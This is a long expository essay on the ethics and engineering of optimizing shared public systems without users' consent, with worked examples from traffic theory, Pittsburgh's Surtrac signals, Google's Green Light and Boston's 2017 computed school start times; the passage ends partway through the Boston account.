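# Optimizing Shared Public Systems Without the Consent of the People They Steer

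## What it means to optimize a shared system without asking its users

A shared public system is a facility that many people must use together, so that one person's use affects the others. Examples include road networks, traffic signals, school buses and electricity grids. Engineers have long tried to run such systems to improve a total, such as hours lost in traffic or peak electricity demand, and software now does much of this work. The software and the organization that runs it together form an optimizer, which measures the system, predicts the effects of its possible actions and picks those that score best on an objective. To improve the total, the optimizer has to change what people do. Drivers wait longer at one light and less at another, take a different road, or pay more at five o'clock than at eleven. Almost none of them individually gave permission. Whether that is acceptable depends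 partly on how the optimizer steers people and on who is left worse off.

### The loop

A computer that optimizes traffic lights uses detectors to count the vehicles on each approach. It uses a model to predict the queues that each possible timing would leave, and scores each timing against an objective, usually total delay. It sets the lights to the timing with the best score, then counts again, because the prediction may have been wrong and the traffic has changed. Every optimizer repeats some version of this loop of measuring, predicting, scoring and acting, whether it controls lights, tolls or thermostats.

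Prediction is hard because people react. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025), a graduate textbook, explains that congestion depends on when, where and how people choose to travel, and that those choices depend on congestion. A useful forecast therefore has to be an equilibrium, in which the predicted choices and the predicted congestion produce each other. Planners who ignore this feedback can make traffic worse without expecting to. In the Braess paradox, which the textbook works through, each driver gains by switching to a new road, but once all of them have switched, every trip takes longer than if they had agreed to stay off it.

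The scoring step raises a different problem. A score that sums or averages over many people is an aggregate objective, and it can improve while some of those people do worse. *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (Wardrop, 1952) treats minimizing the average delay to all vehicles as a reasonable aim for a traffic signal. In one example, a main road carrying 1,000 vehicles an hour crosses a minor road carrying 200. Lengthening the signal's full cycle from 29 to 51 seconds cuts the average delay from 11.6 seconds to 10.3, but drivers on the minor road wait 23 seconds instead of 13, while those on the main road wait about 8 instead of 11.

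The longer cycle has the better average, but the shorter one is better for the worst-served road. Somebody has to choose which measure to use, and therefore who waits, because traffic counts can't show which one is right.

### Four levers

An optimizer can change behavior in four ways. It can allocate time or space, as a traffic light does when it divides green time between two streets. It can set a price, such as a bridge toll that is higher at rush hour. It can give information, as a highway sign does when it shows the minutes to the airport by each of two routes. Or it can set a default, which applies to people who do nothing. For example, an electricity supplier might move all its customers to a tariff that charges less at night and more in the evening, and let those who dislike it switch back.

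The methods of steering people differ in how much choice they leave. A driver at a red light can only wait. A price leaves the choice open to anyone who can afford it. Information and defaults often work as nudges, which change what people choose by presenting the options differently, without removing any or changing their cost much.

### Two roads

The standard argument for steering people uses an example from the English economist Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), in which two roads lead from the same start to the same destination. Pigou wrote that drivers left to themselves would spread out until both roads were equally troublesome. He argued that moving a few drivers to the second road might greatly help those who stayed on the first and hardly hurt anyone on the second, and that a well-chosen tax could bring this about.

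McDonald (2013) traces the passage's history in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. Pigou used the roads to illustrate a mistaken claim about industries with rising costs, not to argue for road tolls. Frank Knight answered in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would charge the efficient price without any tax, and Pigou dropped the example from the second edition. Transport economists revived the example in the 1950s, and McDonald calls it a cornerstone of their field.

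Suppose a wide road always takes 60 minutes, while a narrow road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers on it. The narrow road takes 6 minutes if a tenth of the drivers use it and 60 if all of them do. If nobody directs them, all the drivers take the narrow road, because it is never slower than the wide one and is faster whenever anyone stays off it. Every driver then needs 60 minutes, and the wide road is empty.

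If half the drivers take each road, those on the narrow road need 30 minutes and those on the wide road 60, so the average falls to 45. Nobody is slower than before. With a share *x* of drivers on the narrow road, the average is 60*x*² + 60(1 − *x*), which is lowest when the split is even.

The two patterns are called the user equilibrium and the system optimum, terms that go back to two criteria in Wardrop's paper. In a user equilibrium, no driver can save time if only they switch routes, which here means everyone takes the narrow road. The system optimum has the lowest total travel time. Here it is the half-and-half split, where some drivers could still save time by switching. Wardrop thought the equilibrium was more likely in practice.

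The routes drivers choose for themselves differ from the routes that would minimize total travel time because congestion is what economists call an externality, a harm to people who had no say in the decision. A driver who joins a narrow road considers the length of their own trip but not the seconds they add for everyone behind them. This complicates any complaint about consent, since drivers already delay one another without asking when no system steers them.

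The example is unusually favorable to steering, though. Boyles and colleagues prove that its ratio of 60 to 45, or 4/3, is the largest possible on any network where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic. This ratio is called the "price of anarchy." If times rise with the square of traffic, the maximum is about 1.63, and if they approach infinity as a road fills, there is no maximum. The gap seems to be much smaller in real cities. The same textbook, citing studies of Istanbul and Chicago, puts it at a few percent in typical cases. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) discusses an estimate that puts an upper bound on Singapore's ratio at between 1.11 and 1.22. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair*, by Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues (2025), cites a gap of up to 30%. That is a maximum, so a few percent is probably the better guess for an ordinary city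 on an ordinary day. It can still be a lot of time. In the simulation of Barcelona by Hoffmann and colleagues, perfect coordination saved 670 vehicle-hours.

### What each lever does to the two roads

Allocation is the bluntest method. The authority could issue permits for the narrow road to half the drivers, by odd and even license plates for instance, and the average travel time would drop to 45 minutes. A traffic light that merely held drivers back at the entrance would produce the same split but save no time, because people would join the queue until the wait reached 30 minutes, at which point the narrow road would again take an hour.

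A price can produce the split without the queue. The textbook rule is to charge each driver for the delay that driver causes. If *t*(*x*) is the travel time on a road carrying traffic *x*, and *t*′(*x*) is the rate at which time rises as traffic is added, then the full cost of one more trip is

*t*(*x*) + *x* · *t*′(*x*).

The first term is the driver's own time. The second, the toll, is the small delay the driver causes every other driver on the road, multiplied by the number of those drivers. On the narrow road *t*(*x*) is 60*x*, so the toll is also 60*x*, which at the half-and-half split is 30 minutes' worth of money. The narrow road then takes 30 minutes plus a toll worth another 30, and the wide road takes 60 minutes, so nobody has a reason to switch. The average driving time is 45 minutes.

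Yet each driver's travel time and toll still add up to the equivalent of 60 minutes. For half of them the total is all travel time, and for the other half it is part travel time and part toll. The whole gain, an average of 15 minutes per driver, is in the toll revenue. If the authority returns the money in equal shares, each driver's total falls to 45 minutes. If it spends the money on something drivers do not value, they gain nothing.

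This holds beyond the example. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden studied tolls in networks of this kind in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (2005). According to *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012), they found that when travel times rise in a straight line with traffic, tolls set by this rule do not lower drivers' total cost if that cost includes the toll. Cities that charge tolls, such as Stockholm and New York, therefore also have to decide what to do with the money, and that decision may matter more to drivers than the tolling decision itself.

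The calculation also leaves out differences in how much people would pay to save an hour. On some networks, those differences cause the toll to increase total delay. *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (2019) gives an example in which two equal groups of drivers each have a delay of 2, for a total of 4. When the authority charges the textbook toll, the group that minds paying moves to a road with a delay of 3, while the group that hardly minds stays on a route with a delay of 2, so the total rises to 5. The harm would be milder on the two roads here. The split could still minimize total delay, but the drivers on the fast road would tend to be those who can easily afford the toll.

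A sign that accurately showed current travel times would send everyone to the narrow road, because that is the best choice for each driver. To get the split, an adviser has to send half the drivers the slow way, and any one of them could save about half an hour by ignoring the advice. If half of that group ignore it, the narrow road carries three quarters of the traffic and takes 45 minutes. The overall average is then just under 49 minutes, which preserves three quarters of the gain. But the drivers who follow the advice need an hour while everyone else needs 45 minutes, so they seem to have little reason to keep following it.

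Navigation apps already give drivers route advice, but drivers often ignore it. According to *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025), whether they follow it depends on how credible it seems, the length of the detour, traffic conditions and personal taste. The paper proposes learning from data how drivers respond and planning around those responses. This is sensible engineering, but a program that can predict who will comply could score best by sending those drivers on slower roads.

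Hoffmann and colleagues propose that drivers take turns instead. In the two-road example, each driver would take the fast road one day and the slow road the next, averaging 45 minutes. They prove that such a rota always exists for drivers making the same trip, though it can be long. In Barcelona the median rota was 11 days, and 5% were longer than 90. Taking turns removes the unfairness, but drivers would still be tempted to cheat, since one who ignored the rota while others kept to it would need only 30 minutes every day. Hoffmann and colleagues mention monitoring and expulsion as possible answers, but they expect people who gain on average to mostly comply without them. That seems optimistic for any large city where nobody can see who is cheating.

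The default lever would work through the car's navigation, which could choose the wide road on alternate days unless the driver overrode it. The arithmetic is the same as for advice, but defecting now takes an action, so fewer people would probably do it. Many still would with half an hour at stake, because defaults hold best when each person has little to gain by changing them.

### Consent, and what might stand in for it

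The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that one party consents to another's doing something to them under a certain description of that action. So a driver who agrees to "better traffic lights" has not obviously agreed to wait ten seconds longer so that the main road can move.

Individual consent means informed agreement by each affected person, who is free to refuse. It is express when the person says yes or signs an agreement. Tacit consent is inferred from conduct, such as using a road without protest, but the inference is weak when the person has no other way to get to work. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if they were informed and reasonable. Since nobody has actually agreed, it is really an argument that they have good reason to accept the scheme. That argument is easy to make for the permits on the two roads, where no one ends up slower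 than before, but harder to make to the 200 drivers an hour on Wardrop's minor road.

Collective authorization differs from all of these. A body entitled to decide for a group, such as a legislature, a council or the voters in a referendum, approves the scheme, and its approval is meant to bind even those who voted against it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough.

In practice, individuals often cannot opt out of a change to a shared system. A crossing has one signal plan, and each green second on one street is a red second on the other, so restoring the old 29-second cycle for one driver on the minor road restores it for all 1,200 drivers. If every driver had a veto, the existing plan could never change, even though nobody had consented to it either. By contrast, a household can usually leave an electricity tariff, even if its choice shifts a little of the cost onto its neighbors.

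When people cannot refuse a system, its legitimacy, transparency and contestability matter more. Legitimacy is a decision-maker's standing to steer people who disagree, whether or not the result is good. An elected council that chooses a poor signal plan may have standing that an unappointed contractor with an excellent plan lacks. Transparency means that the people a system affects can find out that it exists, what its objective is, what trade-offs it makes and what effects it has. For the crossing, that would include the fact that traffic on the minor road now waits 23 seconds so that the average wait can fall by about one second. Contestability is the practical ability of affected people to challenge a system and have it changed, paused or reversed. A complaints address provides this only if someone who handles the complaints has the power to restore the old signal cycle.

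## Pittsburgh's adaptive traffic signals

In 2012, nine traffic signals in Pittsburgh's East Liberty neighborhood began to recalculate their green times as often as once a second. Their software, Surtrac (Scalable Urban Traffic Control), came from Carnegie Mellon University. *Surtrac Allows Traffic To Move at the Speed of Technology* (Opdyke, 2019) traces the project to Henry Hillman, a local business leader who disliked waiting at red lights with no cross traffic. In 2009, Hillman suggested to the university's president that Pittsburgh could be a test bed for transportation technology. Hillman's foundation and two others paid for the early work. The city's traffic department helped pick the intersections, and a nonprofit that was redeveloping the neighborhood welcomed the trial. Cities authorize most signal timings in much the same way, leaving the decision to engineers without telling drivers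 beforehand.

### How the software picks the next green

*SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each intersection has its own computer in the roadside cabinet and no central computer directs them. Cameras count vehicles at the stop line, at the exits and farther up each approach. The exit cameras also send data to the next intersection, so its computer can plan for cars as soon as they leave the previous light.

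The computer then groups the vehicles into clusters, such as a queue at a red light or a platoon of cars moving together. It treats the clusters as jobs waiting for a single machine, a standard problem in factory scheduling. The schedule must keep clusters on the same approach in order and cannot split any of them. Among the sequences that remain, the computer looks for the one with the least total delay for all vehicles.

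Suppose ten cars on one street need 20 seconds to clear, two cars on the cross street need 4, and changing the lights takes 5. If the ten go first, the two wait 25 seconds each, a total of 50 vehicle-seconds. If the two go first, the ten wait 9 seconds each, a total of 90, so the ten should go first. But if the ten are still nine seconds away, the two can cross and the lights can change before the ten arrive, and nobody waits. The forecast of arrivals therefore matters as well as the queues.

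The number of possible sequences grows quickly, so the computer builds schedules one cluster at a time. Whenever two partial schedules have served the same clusters and end on the same green, it keeps only the one with less delay. This form of dynamic programming let the pilot system plan for all the traffic expected in the next two minutes and still make a new plan every second.

Each computer also sends its neighbors a forecast of the vehicles its schedule will release toward them, based on how many drivers have recently turned each way. The neighbors add those vehicles to their own plans and send out their own forecasts, so information travels several blocks. The forecasts assume that every intersection will keep to its schedule. Extra rules cover cases when this assumption fails, such as when a short block is about to fill up with cars.

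Under Surtrac, the ordinary signal controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and prevents conflicting greens. For the pilot, the team raised the maximums so that a busy street could keep the light longer. It stored the new settings separately from the old ones, so that each intersection could easily return to its simpler, earlier operation when the optimizer was off. If a camera or network link fails for a long time, the signal can also run on default green times.

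### The 2012 test

To test the system, Smith and colleagues drove the 12 busiest routes across the nine intersections and recorded each trip with a phone GPS app. They made 13 runs of all 12 routes in March 2012 under the old signal timings, and 13 more in June under Surtrac, spread over four periods of the day. The table gives the reductions they found after weighting the routes by traffic.

| Period | Travel time | Waiting time | Emissions (modeled) |
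|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 24% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 29% |
| Afternoon rush | 23% | 36% | 18% |
| Evening | 18% | 28% | 14% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% | 21% |

These are large effects, and traffic was about 5% heavier in June, so lighter traffic does not explain them. Still, the people who built the system also tested it, with only three or four runs per period for each system. The old timings were also a fairly weak baseline, because eight of the nine signals had coordinated plans only for rush hours. At midday, when Surtrac gained most, those signals had each reacted only to their own detectors. A good new midday plan might have achieved part of that gain with much less effort.

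Some drivers lost time. At midday, 11 of the 12 routes improved on every measure, but in each of the other periods only eight improved. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements*, the routes that got worse were generally those that the old rush-hour plans had favored, and none got worse in all four periods. Drivers on those routes can complain about losing an advantage, but it is harder to show that they had a right to it.

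The emissions figures are estimates from a fuel-consumption model, not air measurements. The estimated saving was 247 gallons of fuel a day across 29,940 vehicles, or about two tablespoons per vehicle. Whether many savings of that size can justify one person's long wait is both a philosophical and an engineering question.

The test did not measure effects on pedestrians or cyclists, and it counted a full bus as one vehicle. It also left out drivers on the smaller side streets, who were most at risk from a system that minimizes total delay. Because the second set of runs took place in the month when Surtrac started, it was too early to tell whether faster roads would attract more driving.

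### Pedestrians and Surtrac 2.0

Pedestrians noticed that they were waiting longer at corners while cars idled less, according to Popular Science's *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*. The magazine blames the longer waits on the system's cameras, which pointed at vehicles. "The initial system was very good at moving cars," the city's chief traffic engineer, Nick Ross, told it. In The Pitt News' *traffic signals get smart*, Todd Derr, a volunteer with the cycling group BikePGH, complained that pressing the walk button did not seem to bring the light any sooner, which he thought encouraged jaywalking. A city engineer told the news site TribLive that pedestrians also complained of confusing walk signals when the city installed the system near the Bakery Square development, and that engineers adjusted the timing.

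These complaints aren't measurements, but they fit how the software works. A fixed-cycle signal shows the walk light every minute or two, however few people are waiting. Surtrac could hold the green on a busy street for as long as the maximum allowed, and the delay it minimized didn't include pedestrians' waiting time. Smith and colleagues seem to have noticed the problem early, since they listed better service for pedestrians among the improvements under way after the pilot.

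The city later asked for an upgrade. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* describes new coordination between the traffic lights and walk signals, and a web page where city staff can monitor each intersection and change its minimum and maximum green times. The team expected the share of time with a walk signal to rise by 20% to 70%, depending on the intersection. Presumably the old walk signals had often stayed short even when the parallel green light was long. Government Technology's *Next Chapter for Smart Cities Is Practical, Equitable* (2020) reports that the researchers also adjusted the system to minimize pedestrians' waits.

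The 20% to 70% figure is a forecast from a preliminary analysis of selected intersections, and adding walk time does not reduce waiting proportionally. Suppose a walk signal lasts 9 seconds in a 90-second cycle and people arrive at random. Those who miss it wait up to 81 seconds, and the average wait across all pedestrians is about 36 seconds. Lengthening the signal by half, to 13.5 seconds, reduces that average only to about 33 seconds. A shorter cycle would help a pedestrian who has just missed the light much more, but it tends to delay cars because the lights change more often.

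Surtrac has spread more slowly in Pittsburgh than its developers hoped. It grew from nine intersections to 50, and by 2018 the city had federal and state grants for 150 more, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018). Smith had told The Pitt News to expect nearly 200 by 2019 or 2020. In spring 2022, Popular Science still put the network at 50, with the other 150 planned, though by then 22 cities were using the software. Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) reports that when a bridge near the pilot area closed for almost six months, the signals adapted to the detours, and later to the return of normal traffic, without an engineer retiming them.

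### Max-pressure and learned control

Surtrac needs a forecast of arriving traffic. A simpler method called max-pressure control uses only the queues that exist now. For each movement through an intersection, such as going straight or turning left, the pressure is

*s* · (*q*<sub>in</sub> − *q*<sub>out</sub>),

where *q*<sub>in</sub> is the number of vehicles waiting to make the movement, *q*<sub>out</sub> is the number already waiting on the road it leads to, and *s* is the rate at which vehicles can cross on green. The controller adds up the pressures of all the movements that can go at the same time, and gives the next green to the group with the highest sum. Subtracting *q*<sub>out</sub> keeps it from sending cars into a block that is already full.

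The engineer Pravin Varaiya proved in 2013 that this rule, max-pressure control, keeps queues from growing without limit whenever any signal timing could. It does so without a forecast of traffic, but the proof assumes an idealized network where roads can hold any number of cars. Even with bounded queues, a few people can wait a long time.

Suppose a main road has 12 cars waiting and 2 on the block ahead, while a side street has 3 waiting and none ahead. If *s* is the same for both, the controller compares 10 with 3 and gives the main road the green. It recalculates every ten seconds, long enough for five cars to cross. If four more arrive on the main road in each interval, its queue shrinks by one, and the side street gets its turn after 80 seconds. If five arrive, as they might at rush hour, the main road's pressure stays at 10, and the side street needs 11 waiting cars to get the green.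 With one more car joining each minute, the first three wait eight minutes, and a single car on a street that nobody else uses would wait until rush hour was over.

Engineers can prevent this by capping how long any street stays red, but they set the cap by their own judgment of fairness, not from the formula. They can also compare the total seconds cars have waited instead of the number of cars. In the rush-hour case, the 12 cars on the main road clear in 24 seconds, so at any moment they have waited about 12 seconds each, or 144 in total. If we ignore the blocks ahead, the three cars on the side street reach that total after 48 seconds, and a single car reaches it after 144. Nobody waits eight minutes, but the main road has to stop more often.

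A controller that uses reinforcement learning develops its own rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. It tries different greens, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its behavior to earn more. It can learn effects that nobody wrote into a formula, such as how a green light now will change a queue several blocks away. *PDLight* (2020) combines reinforcement learning with pressure, and varies the length of each green with the expected number of vehicles that will cross. On traffic data from Hangzhou, the actual number followed the same trend as the expected number, but the gap between them widened as the greens got longer.

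A learned rule can be unfair in the same way as a written one, and it can be harder to check. With max-pressure control, anyone can work out by hand how long the side street will wait. A program that has learned to shorten queues may also have learned to make side streets wait too long, and the only way to find out is to test it on cases like a lone car on a side street. If the program keeps learning after installation, those tests are run on the people using the intersection.

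### Whom a signal counts

Choosing what to count can matter more than choosing a method. For example, a crossing might have a main road, a side street and a separate walk signal. On the main road, 12 cars with one person each have waited 10 seconds. On the side street, a bus carrying 30 people has waited 20 seconds. One pedestrian has waited 90 seconds.

| The signal counts | Main road | Side street | Crosswalk | Next green |
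|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 12 | 1 | 0 | Main road |
| People | 12 | 30 | 1 | Side street |
| Longest wait | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 90 seconds | Crosswalk |

Each rule is defensible but would be bad if a city used it for everything. A signal that always served the longest wait would keep stopping platoons of vehicles to let individuals through, and nobody moves for a few seconds each time the lights change.

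The pilot version of Surtrac counted vehicles. Smith told Popular Science that the model works equally well for pedestrians and that the hard part is detecting them, because they stop, turn around and walk against the flow. The team wants to use phone apps, bus GPS and the routes that connected cars share. The magazine reports that in early tests, sharing routes let the system move traffic through the network up to 35% faster. Smith also told Opdyke that drivers who share their routes can get through faster without slowing down those who don't. If that holds up, everyone benefits, but the signals would serve people better if they carry the right device and let it report on them, which leaves out some of the people who were complaining.

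Hendriks's *Equity in traffic light control*, a 2021 master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examines the effects of running traffic signals without a fixed cycle. Conventional Dutch signals run in cycles, so every direction gets a turn. Flowtack, a newer controller, can serve directions in any order and picks the plan it predicts will cause the least delay. Hendriks concludes that this moves traffic control from a mainly egalitarian approach, which prioritizes how equally people wait, toward a relatively utilitarian one, which prioritizes reducing the total wait. Without a cycle, the most efficient plan may leave a lone driver waiting on a side road until rush hour ends. Hendriks calls that unacceptable, but adds that stopping a large group immediately for one driver would be unfair to the group.

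In the thesis, Hendriks tests a compromise in simulations of an intersection in Deventer. The controller counts each driver's delay for more the longer it lasts, and gives each direction a weight that depends on how much traffic it conflicts with. The longest delay fell by more than half a minute, while the average rose by about one second. This is nearly the reverse of the trade-off at Wardrop's crossing, where the longer cycle slightly reduced the average delay but increased delay on the minor road. On a second simulated intersection, the benefit was largest when traffic was most uneven, which is when side streets most need protection. One simulation study of one controller doesn't settle how much fairness adds to average delay in general, but if the increase is this small, some fairness is worth having.

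Hendriks also measures equality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone waits equally long and approaches 1 when a few people do all the waiting. The coefficient is a poor target by itself, because a signal that delayed everyone by two minutes would score a perfect 0. The longest wait is a better guide to whether anyone has been badly treated.

Equal waits can also be unfair, because a minute matters more to some people than to others. McPherson and Mladenović (2014), in *Ethical Principles for the Design of Next-Generation Traffic Control Technology*, imagine someone on a minor road driving to the emergency room while everyone on the main road is going shopping. A signal may keep that driver waiting whether it minimizes total delay or equalizes delay, because it has no information about why people are traveling.

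McPherson and Mladenović compare three rules for a future in which cars can communicate with intersections. They judge each rule by its total benefits and by principles adapted from the philosopher John Rawls, who required equal basic liberties and allowed other inequalities only if they help the worst off. Minimizing total delay fails both tests because it ignores need. An auction would let people pay to show how urgent their trip is, but a rich shopper could outbid a poor patient. This is a harsher version of the problem with road tolls, because the person who pays goes ahead of the person who can't. They prefer a rule that gives everyone a fair supply of priority credits to use on urgent trips, with extra credits for medical needs.

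The credits might not work. People could start trading them for money, which would bring the auction back, or those who are good at managing credits could get priority. It also seems odd to expect people to have saved credits for an emergency, though the proposal would let them claim emergency priority and check the claim afterward. The plan looks a long way from being practical.

The fairness test that Mladenović, McPherson and Abbas propose in *Engineering social justice into self-driving vehicles?* is more useful today. They argue that equal access should be judged over the whole system, not at each intersection. Someone always has to go first, and that is fine as long as the rules don't put the same people at a disadvantage everywhere. By this standard, the drivers who lost time on a few East Liberty routes have a weak complaint, since they probably gained at other hours or on other streets.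 Pedestrians have a much stronger one, because they can lose out at every corner, every day, if a system leaves them out of its objective.

### Google's Green Light

Unlike Surtrac, which changes the lights without anyone's approval, Google's Green Light leaves the decision to an engineer. According to Google Research's *Green Light*, the company uses driving data from Google Maps to infer how an intersection's lights are timed and how often cars stop there. Its software looks for a better timing, such as a few more seconds of green for one street or a different offset between two neighboring signals. City engineers see the recommendation with the supporting data and accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the new timing in their own system, and Google measures traffic again a few weeks later. The service is free to cities and requires no new equipment.

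Google Research advertises potential for up to 30% fewer stops and 10% lower emissions. These figures are based on early data from coordinated intersections, and the emissions figure comes from a model that treats all traffic as a single type of vehicle. Boston's results are more informative. According to the City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program*, the city has used the recommendations at 114 intersections since April 2024. INRIX, a traffic data company, evaluated the second phase of the pilot and found 13.5% less delay and 20% fewer unnecessary stops on average. The best locations had about a third fewer stops, so the advertised 30% is closer to the best results than to the average.

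Even the Boston averages may overstate the program's benefits. Google's software recommends changes where it predicts they will help most, so the figures can't be applied to the whole city. Congested intersections also sometimes improve on their own, and the city's announcement mentions no comparison with similar intersections that kept their old timings. The reported fuel savings of nearly 4,000 gallons a year per recommendation are an estimate.

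Google's *AI for sustainability* estimates that Green Light cut emissions worldwide by more than 13,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, and had made recommendations for roughly 540 intersections by the end of that year. Google measures how vehicles move for at least three weeks before and after each change, then models how much fuel they burned and adjusts the result for the local mix of vehicles. By Google's conversion rate, about 3,000 gasoline cars emit 13,000 tons in a year. That is a worthwhile saving from a free service, but it is small compared with the tens of millions of tons Google counts across nine products.

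Vancouver began a pilot of Google's Green Light on July 17, 2026, and will run it until the end of 2027. Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026) reports that the city doesn't have to follow Google's advice and that Google's software will not connect to the signals. The city will not share its timing plans, and it can leave with 60 days' notice. It made the agreement without competitive bidding because the service depends on Google's proprietary map data and closed machine-learning software. So Vancouver keeps control of its lights, but its engineers can't fully inspect how the software produces a recommendation, and no competitor can use the same data to check it.

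An engineer's approval gives residents a specific, dated change that they can ask someone to explain and undo, which Surtrac's second-by-second decisions do not. How much this protects them depends on what the engineer checks. Boston's announcement does not include the number of recommendations its engineers rejected, which would help show whether the review is more than a formality. It also omits how long pedestrians waited to cross. Engineers who want to protect pedestrians will have to measure those waits themselves, because a timing that saves thousands of drivers a stop can look excellent in Google's results while keeping people waiting at the curb.

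## Boston's computed school start times

On December 7, 2017, Boston Public Schools published a schedule that would change the start times of 84% of its 125 schools the following fall. The district withdrew it fifteen days later. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had produced the schedule with an optimizer. Unlike the engineers who retime traffic signals, the district had spent a year asking the public what they wanted.

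Boston staggers its school day so that one bus can serve several schools each morning. In 2017 most schools started at roughly 7:30, 8:30 or 9:30. *From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) explains that a 1990 policy would have rotated schools through the three slots every five years, but the district never enforced it. By 2017, 74% of high school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later for teenagers. A third of elementary students finished after 4:00. Among elementary students, 10% of white students started before 8:00, compared with 31% of Black and 27% of Latino students, according to WGBH (2017).

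Moving one school's start time changes which buses are free for other schools, and the staff who drew the routes by hand could not easily predict the cost. In spring 2017 the district held a contest, with $15,000 in prize money, for software that could route the buses and choose the start times. Bertsimas, an MIT professor, and two doctoral students, Delarue and Martin, won both parts. The law professor Ellen Goodman points out in The Regulatory Review that the contest brief was entirely technical and did not require a tool that would let the public explore the results.

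### How the software routes the buses

The team's method, BiRD (Bi-objective Routing Decomposition), first assigns students to stops within walking distance, using as few stops as it can. For each school, it then generates many possible bus trips that don't overfill the bus or keep a child on board too long, and picks a small set that covers every stop.

The plan that uses the fewest buses for one school can increase the number the whole city needs. Suppose five buses serve an early school, and a later school needs either four long trips or five short ones. The long trips have to begin before the early school's buses are free, so they need four more buses, for a total of nine. The short trips can begin after the first drop-off, so the same five buses can serve both schools. BiRD therefore keeps several plans for each school and chooses among them for all schools at once to minimize the number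 of buses the district needs. In simulated districts, keeping two plans per school instead of one cut the number of buses by about 20%.

For Boston, BiRD found routes that needed 530 buses instead of 650. The district cautiously removed only 50 in the first year, saving an estimated $5 million, and the average ride stayed at about 23 minutes. The district kept the new routes after it dropped the computed start times. MuckRock's *After early detours, algorithmic bus routing heads for more schools* gives the district's estimate as $3 million to $5 million and notes that the figure is hard to determine because enrollment and needs kept changing. In 2019 a new superintendent was still worried about how many buses ran late.

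### From bus routes to start times

Choosing start times is harder, because every combination of times needs its own bus routes. The district's chief of operations, John Hanlon, put the number of combinations at 1.8 octodecillion, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017). That is how many ways there are to assign one of three start times to each of 120 schools, and no computer could route the buses for every combination.

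Bertsimas and colleagues estimate the cost from pairs of trips instead. Let Δ be the time between the end of one trip and the beginning of the next, and *T* the longest gap that still counts as a good use of a bus. If one bus can serve both trips and Δ is less than *T*, the pair has a cost of

−(1 − Δ/*T*).

A negative cost is a saving. If *T* is 30 minutes, a pair of trips scores −1 if one bus can start the second trip immediately after the first, and −0.5 if there is a 15-minute gap. The pair scores 0 if the gap is 30 minutes or more, or if no single bus could serve both trips. For each pair of schools and each pair of start times, the software adds up the scores for all the pairs of trips in the schools' routing plans. The bus cost of a whole schedule is roughly the sum of these totals over all pairs of schools, with an adjustment that keeps the start times from bunching together.

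Other goals enter the calculation as penalties. A high school that starts before 8:00 adds one, and so does an elementary school that finishes after 4:00. For schools with many special education students, the model penalizes times that their families and staff dislike. An equity penalty can grow with the squared difference between the average results of two groups of schools. The score to minimize is a weighted sum,

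*w*<sub>1</sub> · (bus cost) + *w*<sub>2</sub> · (early high schools) + *w*<sub>3</sub> · (late elementary schools) + …,

in which the district sets the weights. The program takes a starting schedule, picks a few schools at random, finds the best times for them while every other school stays fixed, and repeats this until nothing improves. Because the search can get stuck, it works best from several starting points. It finds good schedules but can't prove that any of them is the best.

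The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs for the district. Starting high schools later and dismissing elementary schools earlier required few or no extra buses. Giving parents the times they preferred was far more expensive. Most favored a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and raising average satisfaction by one point could require dozens more buses and tens of millions of dollars. Parents within every school also disagreed with one another. The district stopped trying to maximize average satisfaction and optimized the broader goals instead. That was reasonable given these results, but it removed the part of the score most likely to reflect how much families disliked a 7:15 start.

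### Vote, schedule and withdrawal

*Adjusting School Start Times*, a November 2017 presentation by Boston Public Schools, counts about 20,000 people as "engaged," but roughly half of those are website views. Most of the rest were the 6,365 parents and 2,102 staff who answered a survey. Another 1,660 people used an online form, and about 400 met with officials. The survey asked people to rate possible start times from 1 to 7. Fewer families responded at schools with more disadvantaged students.

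On December 6, the mayor-appointed School Committee voted unanimously for a policy that listed the goals future schedules should optimize. *Many Boston high-school students will get to sleep in a bit later* (adamg, 2017) relays a WBUR report that the MIT team was supposed to work overnight to prepare the schedules for release. The committee had therefore approved the goals before any family could see how they would affect their school.

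The schedule did very well by the district's chosen measures. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary students finishing after 4:00 would fall from 33% to 15%. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports an expected saving of $12 million a year and a median change in start times of one hour.

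WBUR counted 17 schools, mostly elementary and K-8, that would open at least two hours earlier. At the Mendell Elementary School, dismissal would move from 4:10 to 1:55. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students, would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30. One three-year-old there received her breakfast overnight through a feeding tube, and her family needed almost two hours to get out of the house. The district had promised to make exceptions for schools like the Henderson. The school's high school grades may have made the case harder, but they were a reason to start later.

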